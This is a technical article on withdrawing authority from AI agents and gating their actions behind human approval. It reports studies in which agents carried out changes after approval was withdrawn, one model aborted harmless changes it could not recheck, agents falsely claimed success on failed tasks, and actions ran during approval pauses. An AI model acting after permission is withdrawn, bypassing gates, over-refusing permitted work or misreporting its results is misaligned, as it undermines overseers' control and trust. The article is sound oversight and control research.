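Suppose the shop suspects that dozens of complaints are false and wants to stop the agent altogether. An engineer cancels its task, ends its process and revokes its access token. All three operations report success, but a refund can still go out if the agent had already made a reservation with a provider and a queue had accepted its message. A worker on another machine could then pick up the message and use the reservation to issue the refund, as Zhu and Wang (2026) describe in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*.

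The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and its *Tasks* extension covers tool calls that run for a long time. Under *Tasks*, a request to cancel such a call "signals intent", and the server must acknowledge it but needn't stop the work. The task may still show as working afterwards, and it may end as completed. The program that sent the request is allowed to delete everything it holds about the task immediately afterwards. For a refund that would be a mistake, since the task's identifier may be the easiest way to find out whether the money moved.

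Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another, is no stricter about cancellation. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes an operation for cancelling a task, but Zhu and Wang describe it as an attempt that doesn't guarantee all the work has stopped. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for Google's version of the call, developers should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancelling, so a lack of updates is poor evidence that the task has stopped making payments.

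Ending an agent's process doesn't necessarily stop the actions it set in motion. If the agent has marked an order "refund due", a nightly job that pays every order with that mark will still pay it after the agent has stopped.

Revoking a token is more complicated. Under OAuth, a program often holds a short-lived *access token*, which it shows to services, and a *refresh token*, with which it obtains new access tokens. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, define the standard way to revoke either. It leaves several gaps:

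- An issuer must support the revocation of refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends support for access tokens. If the issuer doesn't offer it, access tokens that are already out stay valid for a while.
- Some access tokens are self-contained, which means a service can check them without contacting the issuer. The service won't learn of a revocation unless the builder adds a separate channel for it.
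- The invalidation is immediate in principle, but some servers may hear of it later than others.
- The issuer returns the same success code for a token it has revoked and for one it doesn't recognise. An engineer who pastes the wrong string gets a success message while the real token keeps working.

If the agent obtained a self-contained access token at 13:55 that lasts an hour, and the engineer revokes the refresh token at 14:03, the agent could keep requesting refunds for another 52 minutes. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention short-lived access tokens as one way to limit this. A newer draft, *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), lets a security tool ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens with one request. That would help an engineer who doesn't know how many tokens exist, but it wouldn't remove a message from a queue.

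### Proving that nothing more will follow

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that establishes whether a withdrawn authority can still cause an effect. It gives each period of authority a number, called an *epoch*. Suppose the manager's permission for the agent to issue refunds is in epoch 4 when he withdraws it:

1. A central ledger closes epoch 4 and moves to epoch 5. From then on, nobody can issue, pass on or enlarge authority under epoch 4, and nobody has authority under epoch 5 until the manager grants it. In the same write, the ledger fixes a list of every service and queue that the old authority could reach, and of every message already sent under it.
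2. The program running the shutdown finds everything that still depends on epoch 4, such as tasks, credentials, queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations.
3. Each protected service installs a barrier that refuses anything arriving later under epoch 4. It then issues a receipt for each relevant request that it accepted before the barrier.
4. Every message on the list must end in exactly one way. A listed service accepts it, a barrier refuses it, or it expires.
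5. A separate verifier combines the signed reports from all the services and answers yes, no or undetermined.

Closing the epoch doesn't by itself stop work that already has permission, because the payment service may not have heard about it yet. The sequence at the shop could look like this:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:00 | The ledger closes epoch 4 | The agent can't obtain or pass on new authority |
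| 14:03:01 | An $80 refund on another order reaches the payment service | The service has no barrier yet and accepts it |
| 14:03:02 | The payment service installs its barrier | It issues a receipt for the $80 refund |
| 14:03:05 | The $500 refund on order 1042 arrives from a queue | The service refuses it |
| 14:03:09 | The verifier has a complete report from every service | It answers yes |

The receipt shows that the $80 refund came after the manager's withdrawal but before the barrier. Zhu and Wang never compare the ledger's numbering with the payment service's. Whether the payment service must refuse a request depends only on the order within its own log, so differences between clocks can't change the result.

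Messages in transit need their own accounting because each service may truthfully report that it has no work left while a message is on its way between them. Let $T$ be the ledger's list of messages sent under the old authority, $S$ the messages that services report having sent, and $R$ those with a final receipt. The verifier requires

$$S = T = R,$$

message by message. Matching totals wouldn't be enough, since one lost message and one counted twice would cancel out.

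A "yes" means that no listed service will accept another effect under epoch 4, and that there is a receipt for every relevant effect accepted before a barrier. If the verifier has found a live task or an unfinished message, it returns "no", even when other evidence is missing. If it has found neither, but a report is missing or two reports conflict, it returns "undetermined". Waiting alone never changes a "no" or an "undetermined" to a "yes".

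Some services don't provide enough evidence for a verifier to answer "yes". For example, a courier's website might offer no list of bookings and no way to block them. The shop would then see the same evidence whether nothing was left there or a delayed booking was about to go through, and "yes" would be wrong in the second case. The verifier should answer "undetermined", and the shop has to telephone the courier.

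### What the tests cover

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases, and all 17 came out as they had specified beforehand. The most informative ones used the same late effect under different controls. A worker process scheduled an effect, acknowledged a cancellation, and then tried to carry the effect out anyway:

| Control in place | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
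| Cancellation and a closed epoch | 1 of 1 |
| Cancellation, a closed epoch and a barrier | 0 of 2 |

The barrier also held in one case after a restart and in another where a second process had loaded the old state before the shutdown. Since the effect was already scheduled in every row, the comparison shows fairly clearly that the barrier blocked it.

They also wrote a separate checker that shares no code with the system, and it agreed with all 17 results. To test whether it would detect false records, they altered recorded runs in 44 ways, for example by moving a message's sending time to after the shutdown. They recomputed the digests so that the changes could not be detected from a digest mismatch. The checker rejected all 44 altered records.

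All of this ran locally, and the "effects" were entries in a file. No payment company, queue provider or real MCP server took part, so the tests show that the program follows its own rules but reveal little about how well outside services would supply the evidence. The proofs also depend on the list of services being complete and every service enforcing its barrier. A forgotten script with its own payment key, which wouldn't be on the list, could still pay after a "yes". A provider that stays offline can also prevent a "yes" indefinitely.

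The full protocol is probably more than one shop needs. The small service that holds the only payment key can enforce the barrier, and the database already orders withdrawals of authority and payments. The list of queues, scheduled jobs and tokens is worth copying, since an engineer is unlikely to remember all of them during an emergency.

### Work that a second authority supports

When one person withdraws authority, other people's authority remains in force. If one program sends refunds for both a manager and a finance director, and the manager withdraws his permission, shutting the program down would also stop the finance director's refunds. Letting it run unchanged could allow the manager's old refunds to continue under her name.

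Zhu and Wang record which authority each piece of work uses and which others would be sufficient. If either the manager or the finance director could authorise a refund alone, it may continue after the manager's withdrawal. The system must first check the finance director's current permission and switch the refund to it in one step, without changing the operation or widening its effect. If the refund needed both of them, it can't continue. In the tests, the system accepted a switch to a second authority's current epoch and refused work that presented only one of two required authorities.

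This means that if the supervisor with the suspicious photo withdraws her approval but the manager has also approved the refund, it may still legitimately go out. She may have meant "I no longer vouch for this" or "nobody should pay this", and a single button can't show which. The gate could offer both options, with the second placing a hold on order 1042 that blocks every approval until someone with the authority lifts it.

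To handle a revocation while work is under way, the gate must record where each permission came from. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has scheduled a data export when the organisation revokes its manager's permission. If the agent's right to export depended entirely on that manager, the export must stop. If the organisation had also granted the right to the agent directly, the export may go ahead. A list of who may do what would be identical in both cases before the revocation, so it can't show whether the export should stop.

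Choi and colleagues prove how much such a list can hide. Take a chain in which the organisation grants a right to the first of $N$ agents, who passes it to the second, and so on. Earlier members of the chain can also make direct grants to later ones, skipping those in between. There are

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

possible direct grants of this kind, and none changes who has the right today. Any of them could decide who keeps it after a revocation. With ten agents there are 45, so a single list of current permissions is compatible with about 35 trillion different histories. Recording which of the 45 exist takes only 45 bits, so there is little reason not to keep the grants themselves.

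They also gave four language models pairs of cases with identical current permissions but opposite correct answers after a revocation. When the models had only a short extract of the events, they got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When they were also given a trusted system's current decision, they got both right in 15 or 16. The extracts probably left out the grants that mattered, so the low scores aren't simply due to poor reasoning. Either way, the shop's agent should check with the gate that it still has authority rather than try to work it out from the conversation.

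### How agents respond when authority changes

An agent that learns of a withdrawal might stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a local service. The instructions permitted the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, a factual notice, or a tool for checking the current status.

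Without protection at the service, these are the runs in which agents completed the task through an unauthorised change:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs where it used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
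| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's interface blocked some of its runs as possible cybersecurity work, so its figures come from a non-random subset of the tasks.

The first column is partly unfair to the agents, since in many of these runs they could not have found out that the approval was gone. But they could have seen 14 of the 36 changes with the data-reading tools they already had, and GPT-5.6 Sol still made the unauthorised change in 8 of those 14 cases and Gemma in 13. The status tool mainly helped the one model that used it regularly.

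Notices worked much better, but they have to arrive in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model had sent the final write together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it. A withdrawal can always come after the last thing an agent reads, so the service that makes the change has to check the authority itself. When Santos-Grueiro's service did this, no unauthorised change went through, but that result follows from the design because the service and the scoring applied the same rule.

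Agents can also be too cautious. In a simpler experiment, each model received a flag if an approval had become invalid and had to choose between committing and aborting. Qwen committed 207 of 215 flagged changes. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 harmless changes, on the grounds that it couldn't recheck them. The experiment gave it no way to do so, and it may abort fewer harmless changes in practice.

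Ordinary success measures can miss actions taken after permission is withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test for agents: an address change, a return and a cancellation. When the permission was revoked just before the first change, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet all went ahead in all three tasks. The official scorer gave full marks each time because it checks only the final database. All four models held back when they received a notice.

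Two longer tasks followed agents on OpenHands, the coding platform, as they fixed a bug, ran the tests and published the result. The instructions named a command for checking the approval, and told the agent to publish to a separately approved staging area if it lost permission for the live one. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did both tasks twice under every condition, which makes 12 runs per condition:

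- With permission intact and a check at the publishing service, all 12 published to the live area.
- When the permission disappeared silently and the service checked only the state of the code, all 12 still published there. The code passed its tests every time.
- When the service also checked the permission, none did. Eleven published to staging and one stopped.

No agent in the last group used the status command before first trying to publish. The agents changed their approach after the refusal. Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs, mostly because they hit errors or limits, so their results are weak evidence of how they handle a withdrawal.

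The fallback in the instructions probably explains much of this good behaviour. In the 18 service tasks, each model had an authorised way forward in 42 of its protected runs. GPT found it in 30 and Sonnet in 16. When the shop's payment service refuses the refund on order 1042, it should tell the agent that the supervisor has withdrawn her approval, that no other payment on the order may replace the refund, and that the complaint now goes to a member of staff.

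## Testing that nothing happens before the decision

A payment service that rechecks the supervisor's authority can refuse the $500 refund on order 1042, but it doesn't handle the shop's e-mails. The agent may already have e-mailed the customer to say the money is on its way while the supervisor is still reading the proposal. Her screen shows "pending" whether or not the e-mail has gone out, because it shows the state of the run and not what has left the shop. To find out whether the gate holds everything back, a builder has to watch the effects themselves, such as e-mails and payments.

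### Building the test

The test replaces the outside world with a log:

1. Swap each tool that has an outside effect for a stand-in that writes one line to a log, exactly at the commit point, where the real tool would hand over the e-mail or send the payment request. An earlier line would also count preparation that the tool could still abandon.
2. Decide what counts as a failure before the first run, as a question with a yes-or-no answer. Here the test fails if the log has any entry while the refund is pending.
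3. Replace the model with a script that always requests the same actions. The pause belongs to the framework, so a model would only add cost and chance.
4. Start the run, hold back the decision and read the log.
5. Refuse the refund, wait, and read the log again.

For the refund and a sibling action that e-mails the customer, the test might look like this:

```
log = empty list

issue_refund(order, amount):
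    append (now, "refund", order, amount) to log    # commit point
send_email(order, text):
    append (now, "email", order, text) to log       # commit point

# scripted plan: both branches start in the same step
branch A:
    if pause_for_approval("Refund $500 on order 1042?") == "approve":
        issue_refund(1042, 500)
branch B:
    send_email(1042, "We have refunded your $500.")

start the run and wait until it reports "paused"
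wait 5 seconds without answering
if log is not empty: FAIL "effect before the decision"

answer "refuse" to every pending request
wait until the run ends, then 5 seconds more
if log is not empty: FAIL "effect despite the refusal"
```

Each wait must be longer than the slowest stand-in takes to run. An empty log can also mean that the test is broken, so the test needs two control runs. It must fail when the pause is removed, and the log must show exactly one refund and one e-mail when every request is approved.

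*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to contain faults that spread from one agent to others, scored its runs from separate records at each destination rather than from the runtime's own journal. A team that later repeats the test with real services should do the same, since a runtime that loses track of an e-mail will probably leave it out of its journal too. Zhan and colleagues also wrote down their predictions before each experiment. Three of the first four predictions were not supported, which would have been easy to play down if they had chosen the criteria afterwards.

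### Six frameworks

Khan ran tests of this kind for the July 2026 study that set out the four promises. There were five probes, each a minimal workflow with one possible failure:

- **Sibling action.** Does an action run while a parallel branch waits for approval?
- **Late refusal.** Has that action already happened when the person refuses?
- **Double execution.** Does an action placed before the pause run again after approval?
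- **Cancellation.** Does an action take effect after the caller has seen that the run is cancelled?
- **Timeout.** Does an action take effect after the caller has seen that time ran out?

| Framework and version | Sibling ran during the pause | Refusal came too late | Action ran twice | Effect after cancellation | Effect after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes in a worker thread, no in async code | Yes |
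| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes in a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes in a worker thread, no in async code | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes in a worker thread, no in async code | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No gate to test | No gate to test | No result | Yes in a worker thread | No, but the error itself came late |
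| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each verdict was the same in at least three separate environments. CrewAI has no entry in the first two columns because the tested version prompted for human feedback only after the tool had run.

In all five frameworks with a gate before execution, the sibling action ran during the pause. Two of the five are editions of one design, which leaves four independent designs that organise parallel work differently. LangGraph works in rounds, LlamaIndex reacts to events, Microsoft's framework passes messages between components, and OpenAI's toolkit runs the calls from one model turn side by side. A single programming mistake therefore can't explain the shared result. Khan leaves open whether the cause is a common design habit or the asynchronous programming tools they all build on.

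The pause stops its own branch, but the sibling branch carries on. The sibling finishes before the framework hands control back to the program that could deliver the supervisor's answer, so she can't refuse quickly enough to stop it. The second column is therefore a consequence of the first, not a separate defect. On LangGraph, Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the sibling action ran in all 20 trials at each length. In another demonstration, a real web request from the sibling reached a local server 512 milliseconds before the refusal. The script set that delay, and a person would take much longer to refuse.

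The e-mail in the test has no approval pause. If the shop adds one to the e-mail tool, a framework that honours both pauses will hold both the refund and the e-mail. The danger is that a builder marks only the refund and assumes the pause also holds the actions around it. Khan found no framework documentation that warned that sibling actions continue during an approval pause.

### Which siblings get through

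A hand-written probe might happen to hit an unusual arrangement. Khan therefore generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them on LangGraph. Each was a branching tree of three to eight steps, with one approval pause in a random place, one to three actions with effects, and harmless reads for the rest. The results depended entirely on where an action stood in relation to the pause:

| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
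|---|---|
| Parallel branch, same round as the pause | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel branch, later round | 0 of 331 |
| After the pause on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

LangGraph runs steps in rounds. It starts every step that is ready, waits for them all to finish, and then works out the next round. A pause doesn't interrupt the current round, but it stops LangGraph from starting the next one. If a refund step pauses for approval in round two, an e-mail in the same round still goes out. A courier booking in round three waits, even if it is on another branch and nothing in the workflow connects it to the refund.

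This makes the behaviour predictable but fragile. Suppose the e-mail branch looks up the customer's language before writing the message, which puts the e-mail in round three, after the pause. If a developer later removes the look-up, the e-mail moves to round two and goes out before the decision, even though nobody has changed the refund or its approval. The shop should therefore rerun the test after every change to the workflow, including changes that seem unrelated to the gate.

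The sweep covers only LangGraph, because its users define the workflow themselves. For the other frameworks, Khan would have needed an extra program to turn random trees into events or model turns, and the sweep would partly have measured that program.

### Actions that run twice

To test for double execution, the script puts an action before the pause in the same step, approves, and counts the log entries. In both editions of LangGraph the count was two, because a resumed step starts again from its first line. In all 1,000 random workflows, the paused step started again, but every action that had finished in another step ran only once.

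A system that puts effects after the pause, as LangChain advises, should pass the probe. Khan also found a less visible problem in LangGraph's "sync" mode, which is meant to save each step before the next one starts. LangGraph wrote a finished step's results and the checkpoint that follows it to storage without guaranteeing their order. After a crash at the same injected point, one machine repeated the finished step and its effect, while another did not. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate, and three proposed code changes would enforce the order. Until a builder has confirmed that the installed version includes such a fix, "sync" mode is not enough to prevent a refund from being paid twice, and the payment service still has to recognise repeated requests.

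The other three frameworks with a gate passed because they keep the results of finished work when they resume. A framework can therefore pause and resume without executing the same work twice.

### Actions that arrive late

In the cancellation test, the stand-in waits a few seconds before it writes to the log. The test cancels the run during that wait, records when the caller sees the cancellation, then keeps checking the log and fails if an entry appears after that time.

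Whether the refund tool passed or failed depended on how it was written, which the supervisor can't see. Python's async code hands back control whenever it waits for something, and a cancellation can take effect at those points. A tool that runs in a worker thread has no such points, so the framework reports that the run has stopped while the thread goes on to pay the refund. In JavaScript, even async code kept going, because the language has no way to interrupt a promise, the object it usually uses to represent unfinished work.

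Timeouts produced more variety:

- LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run in the tested versions, so Khan set a deadline from outside. The action took effect after it.
- LlamaIndex passed.
- OpenAI's toolkit refuses to attach its time limit to a tool that it can't interrupt, so the unsafe combination never gets as far as running.
- CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline, let the action take effect, and only then reported that time had run out.

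CrewAI technically passed, because nothing happened after the error appeared. But its time limit hadn't stopped anything, and Khan listed the behaviour as a separate kind of failure. A team writing its own test should check that nothing happens after the deadline, as well as after the error message.

Khan's LangGraph result is for a deadline on a whole run, so it doesn't show how LangGraph's built-in time limit for single steps behaves. According to LangChain, version 1.2.0 had already introduced that limit, but only for async steps. The same release added a graceful stop, which takes effect after the current round has finished, so any other action in that round will still happen.

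### What a journal solves

Temporal keeps a journal of finished steps, so it might be expected to avoid these problems. Khan ran the probes on Temporal server 1.31.2 with automatic retries switched off, so that a retry couldn't be mistaken for a failure of the pause.

Khan placed an action before the approval, shut down the program running the workflow, and had a new one replay the whole history. Because of the journal, the action took effect only once. However, the sibling action in another branch ran while the workflow was waiting for a decision. Refusing it afterwards had no effect, so the customer still gets the e-mail. Khan doesn't count this as a broken promise, because Temporal never suggests in its documentation that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

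Whether a step completed its action after cancellation depended on *heartbeats*, signals that a long-running step sends to show that it is still running. Temporal delivers cancellations through them. A step that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and did nothing further, while an otherwise identical step without them completed its action after the caller had seen the run cancelled. A step that overran its time limit also completed its action late. Moving the refund agent to Temporal would therefore prevent repeated steps, but the shop would still need something to hold the e-mail.

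### How often agents trigger it

A sibling action can run before the decision only if the agent starts it in the same step as the pause. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted the turns in which they made a consequential call together with a harmless look-up. GPT-4o did this in 14% of the runs where it made the consequential call, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The other three hardly ever did, but they also never combined two harmless look-ups, so the service that relayed the requests may have caused the low rates. In tests using another route, with newer models replacing two of the three, the rates were 8% for Llama 3.3, 2% for Gemini and zero for DeepSeek.

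Khan then ran four models on the three tasks most likely to produce the combination, and passed the results to LangGraph:

| Model | Runs where the action happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

Whenever a model produced the combination, the action leaked. GPT-4o gave similar results on LlamaIndex (121 leaks in 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 leaks).

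The figure of 215 from the live runs measures how often models gave Khan's particular workflow an opportunity to leak. It doesn't mean that 18% of refunds escape a properly attached gate. The workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another, an arrangement that always leaks on LangGraph. If a builder instead put the pause inside the refund tool, as LangChain describes, the refund would wait and the sibling calls that ran would be harmless look-ups.

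The opportunity was rarer on ordinary tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls by GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, the customer-service test. Both models often looked up information in parallel but mostly made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns with a consequential call also included a look-up. GPT-4o put two or more changes into 9 of its 52 turns with a consequential call, and Claude never did.

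Those nine turns are the risky ones because both actions had outside effects, and pausing one would not have stopped the other. Some tasks make such turns more likely. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent actions, such as releasing software and notifying the team, the model requested both in the same turn in all 500 runs. "Refund the customer and tell them" has the same form. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two changes, though a model may make them in separate turns.

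There is less evidence from actual use. Khan found 13 reports from other users about related failures in the public issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concerned repeated execution, five concerned parallel pauses and two concerned cancellation. None described a sibling action that ran while somebody was deciding. Such failures may be rare, or users may not have noticed them.

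Several of the models are also old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which date from 2024 and account for 189 of the 215 leaks. Newer models might combine actions more or less often, so these rates are not a reliable guide to current agents. The framework probes don't have this weakness because they used no model.

### What has changed since

Frameworks also change quickly. The LangGraph (2026) release page lists version 1.2.24, dated 20 November 2026, 17 patch releases after the one Khan tested. LangChain's current guide still says that a paused step restarts from its beginning, and doesn't mention what its sibling steps do in the meantime.

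LangChain's ready-made approval function has changed more. In a new "per-call" mode, each call that needs approval raises its own request, and the program answers it by identifier instead of by its position in a list. LangChain's guide to the function says that a call that doesn't need approval "runs right away". In the guide's example, that call only reads data, but if the shop forgot to mark its e-mail tool as needing approval, the e-mail would also go out immediately. LangChain documents the sibling behaviour in the new mode but doesn't prevent it. It recommends the mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

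The older mode, which is still the default, collects all the requests from one turn into a single pause. LangChain's JavaScript reference page places this pause before the tools run, which suggests that the other tool calls from that turn wait too. But according to the same page, automatically approved tools execute immediately. A builder can find out whether those calls wait faster by running the log test than by comparing the two statements.

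Zhan and colleagues reviewed the documentation and released code of newer versions, including LangGraph 1.2.16, OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0 and CrewAI 1.15.28. Every check before an effect still ran inside the framework's process, and none sat at the component that carries out the effect. The OpenAI SDK still couldn't stop a synchronous tool after a cancellation. CrewAI had a hook that runs before each tool call and could hold an action, but some errors in the hook let the call go ahead. The review did not rerun Khan's probes, so a team should run them on the exact version it has installed. The probes need no model or access key.

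### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a small separate program that every effect must ask for permission. The builder puts a wrapper around each tool. Before the tool acts, the wrapper sends SoundGate the run's identifier, a key for this action, and a flag that shows whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then checks, in this order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
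2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the repeat.
3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

The wrapper performs the effect only after a release. In the shop's test, LangGraph would still start the e-mail during the pause, but SoundGate would stop it. If the supervisor refuses both requests, nothing goes out. If she approves and LangGraph reruns a step, SoundGate refuses the repeated action because it has the same key. SoundGate also refuses a worker thread that survives a cancellation. The agent can keep reading records while it waits, since reads don't pass through SoundGate.

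SoundGate blocked every failure Khan found on the six frameworks. On Temporal, Khan reports a test with only the sibling action. SoundGate held that action during the pause and refused a second attempt after the rejection. In the 1,200 live runs, no action got through before its decision. SoundGate also has to let legitimate work pass, and in 20 τ-bench episodes with immediate approval, it released all 20 changes the agent requested.

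The wrapper supplies the approval flag, so a tool with the wrong flag runs without approval. Keys apply only within one run, so the same refund proposed in a new run looks like a new action. SoundGate doesn't check whether order 1042 is still at version 7. It also can't recall an action after releasing it, so if the supervisor cancels a moment later, the payment may still arrive after her screen shows that the run has stopped. The shop's own records and the payment service have to cover these cases.

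#### Verification

Khan checked SoundGate's rules much more thoroughly than most builders would. One proof covers the logic when requests arrive one at a time. A search of all possible orderings, with up to four runs and three keys, covered about 75 million states without finding a violation. Another proof extends the result to any number of runs and keys.

All three concern a mathematical model of the program. To compare the model with the real code, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations on both and found no difference in their states after any of them. Another tool tried every ordering of two competing threads on the real code. These results are strong evidence that the code matches the model, but they don't prove it.

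The effort uncovered two bugs that ordinary tests had missed. In one, an agent could resubmit a held action with the approval flag switched off. SoundGate released it, then released it again after a later approval. In the other, a late rejection could mark an action as rejected when it had already gone out. Khan also inserted five deliberate faults into the repaired code, the same precaution as removing the pause in the shop's own test, and the tests caught all five.

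#### Cost

A decision takes about 53 microseconds when SoundGate keeps its records only in memory. Writing each decision to disk before answering raises this to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds, still far less time than a supervisor takes. The wrapper is 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript and requires no change to the framework. An outage is more disruptive than the delay, because the wrapper must refuse every action while SoundGate is down, and no refunds go out.

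Finding all the tools that need a wrapper takes the most work. SoundGate's guarantee holds only with complete mediation, and any tool that is missed can run without approval. Khan's scanner finds direct calls to listed tools but misses calls that the program assembles at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries.

The operating system can enforce the rule more reliably. Khan confined the tools so that they could reach nothing on the network except SoundGate. If the builder forgets to wrap an e-mail tool, it fails with an error on first use, and the builder notices. Effects that don't use the network need a separate restriction. In one test, a tool without a wrapper could write a file, open a local connection and share memory, but a stricter setting blocked all three.

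Keeping the payment key from the agent gives a shop much of the same protection, but Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's credentials. An agent on such a machine can use those credentials directly and bypass the wrapped tool.

### What zero failures prove

A single failed run shows that a gate can let an action through before the decision, but a clean run is evidence that the gate works only if the run could have failed.

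If the plan is scripted, the framework version stays the same and nothing depends on timing, the test will give the same result every time, so one clean run is enough for that workflow. Other workflows need their own tests, as the e-mail that moved from round three to round two shows. One run also can't rule out a race between two operations. After the same crash, LangGraph's storage problem produced a duplicate on one machine but not on another, so tests that involve crashes or threads need to be repeated with different delays and on different machines.

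Runs with a live model vary, and there the number of runs matters. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a streak 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean runs, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If it handles 2,000 refunds a month, up to about 20 could still have an effect before anyone has decided. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs.

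Published limits can be slightly higher than the rule of three gives because they use a stricter formula. Khan gives a limit of 1.3% for no failures in 300 runs. Deng and colleagues found no forbidden effects in 100 refused cases for each of three newer models, and they give a limit of 3.7%, compared with 3% under the rule of three.

Only runs that could have failed should count. SoundGate had no leaks in 1,200 live runs, but the dangerous combination occurred in only 215 of them, and the 300 DeepSeek runs would have been clean with no gate at all. Counting only the 215 gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.4%, not the 0.25% that all 1,200 would suggest. The shop should likewise count only the runs in which the agent requested a refund and a message in the same turn, and use the script to produce that combination if the model seldom does.

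The runs must also resemble the shop's real work. Three hundred repeats of the broken-parcel complaint are weak evidence of how the agent handles a double charge. When the shop switches to a new model, it must restart the count.

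## Testing that the decision governs what happens

A gate can hold every refund and e-mail until the supervisor answers and still fail to act on her answer. A $500 refund may go out after she presses Refuse, or fail to go out after she presses Approve. To test whether her decision controls the payment, a builder has to run the same case twice, changing only her answer.

### The same case with two answers

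The test takes three steps:

1. Save a copy of everything the case depends on, including order 1042 at version 7, the conversation and the agent's pending proposal.
2. Start from the copy, approve the refund, let the run finish, and read the payment service's records.
3. Restore the copy, refuse the refund, let the run finish, and read the same records.

The copy has to include the proposal. If the agent restarted from the customer's message, it might propose a refund in one run and a voucher in the other, and the builder couldn't tell whether the model or the decision caused the difference.

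| After approval | After refusal | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| $500 paid once | Nothing paid | The decision controls the refund |
| $500 paid once | $500 paid | The system ignores the answer |
| Nothing paid | Nothing paid | The refund doesn't work, so the refusal proves nothing |
| Nothing paid | $500 paid | The system has the answers the wrong way round |

The gate needs both a refusal test and an approval test. A broken refund tool that never pays would pass the refusal test, as would the system that Deng and colleagues built to abstain every time. The approval test alone would miss a system that pays no matter which button the supervisor presses.

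The builder should check payment records rather than the agent's account of its actions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the database in 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models. Agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks. In the paper's example, an agent reports a $686 refund to the customer's card, but the database has no record of one. Asking a second model to judge the transcript didn't help much. None of the five judges scored above 0.65 with any of the prompts tried, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models may report more accurately, but a test that reads the database doesn't depend on the accuracy of the agent's report.

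A builder who checks the right record too early can still get the wrong result. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) gave agents tasks in a live storage service where changes take time to reach every site. In 23 of 56 copying tasks, the file wasn't at its destination within the 30-second deadline. The agents reported 21 of those 23 as complete, and in 20 cases they had looked something up first, such as whether the service had accepted the job. For deletions, a single independent check at the time of the agent's report wrongly passed 9 of 16 failures. Orzechowski and colleagues therefore kept checking until the deadline.

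In a refund test, checking the log too early is most dangerous in the run where the approver refuses, because the log will be empty whether the refusal worked or the payment is still on its way.

### How models lose approved work

Deng and colleagues ran paired tests on models, on the frameworks that pause and resume their actions, and on finished workflows. They tested each of three models on 100 retail cases based on τ-bench, running each case once with approval and once with refusal. No model caused an effect that had been refused. The models completed 293 of the 300 approved cases: 100 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 97 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 96 for GPT-6.1 Sol. In another 72 pairs, Deng and colleagues added pressure, such as an urgent delivery or an older, broader consent earlier in the conversation. The models stopped every refused action and completed every approved one.

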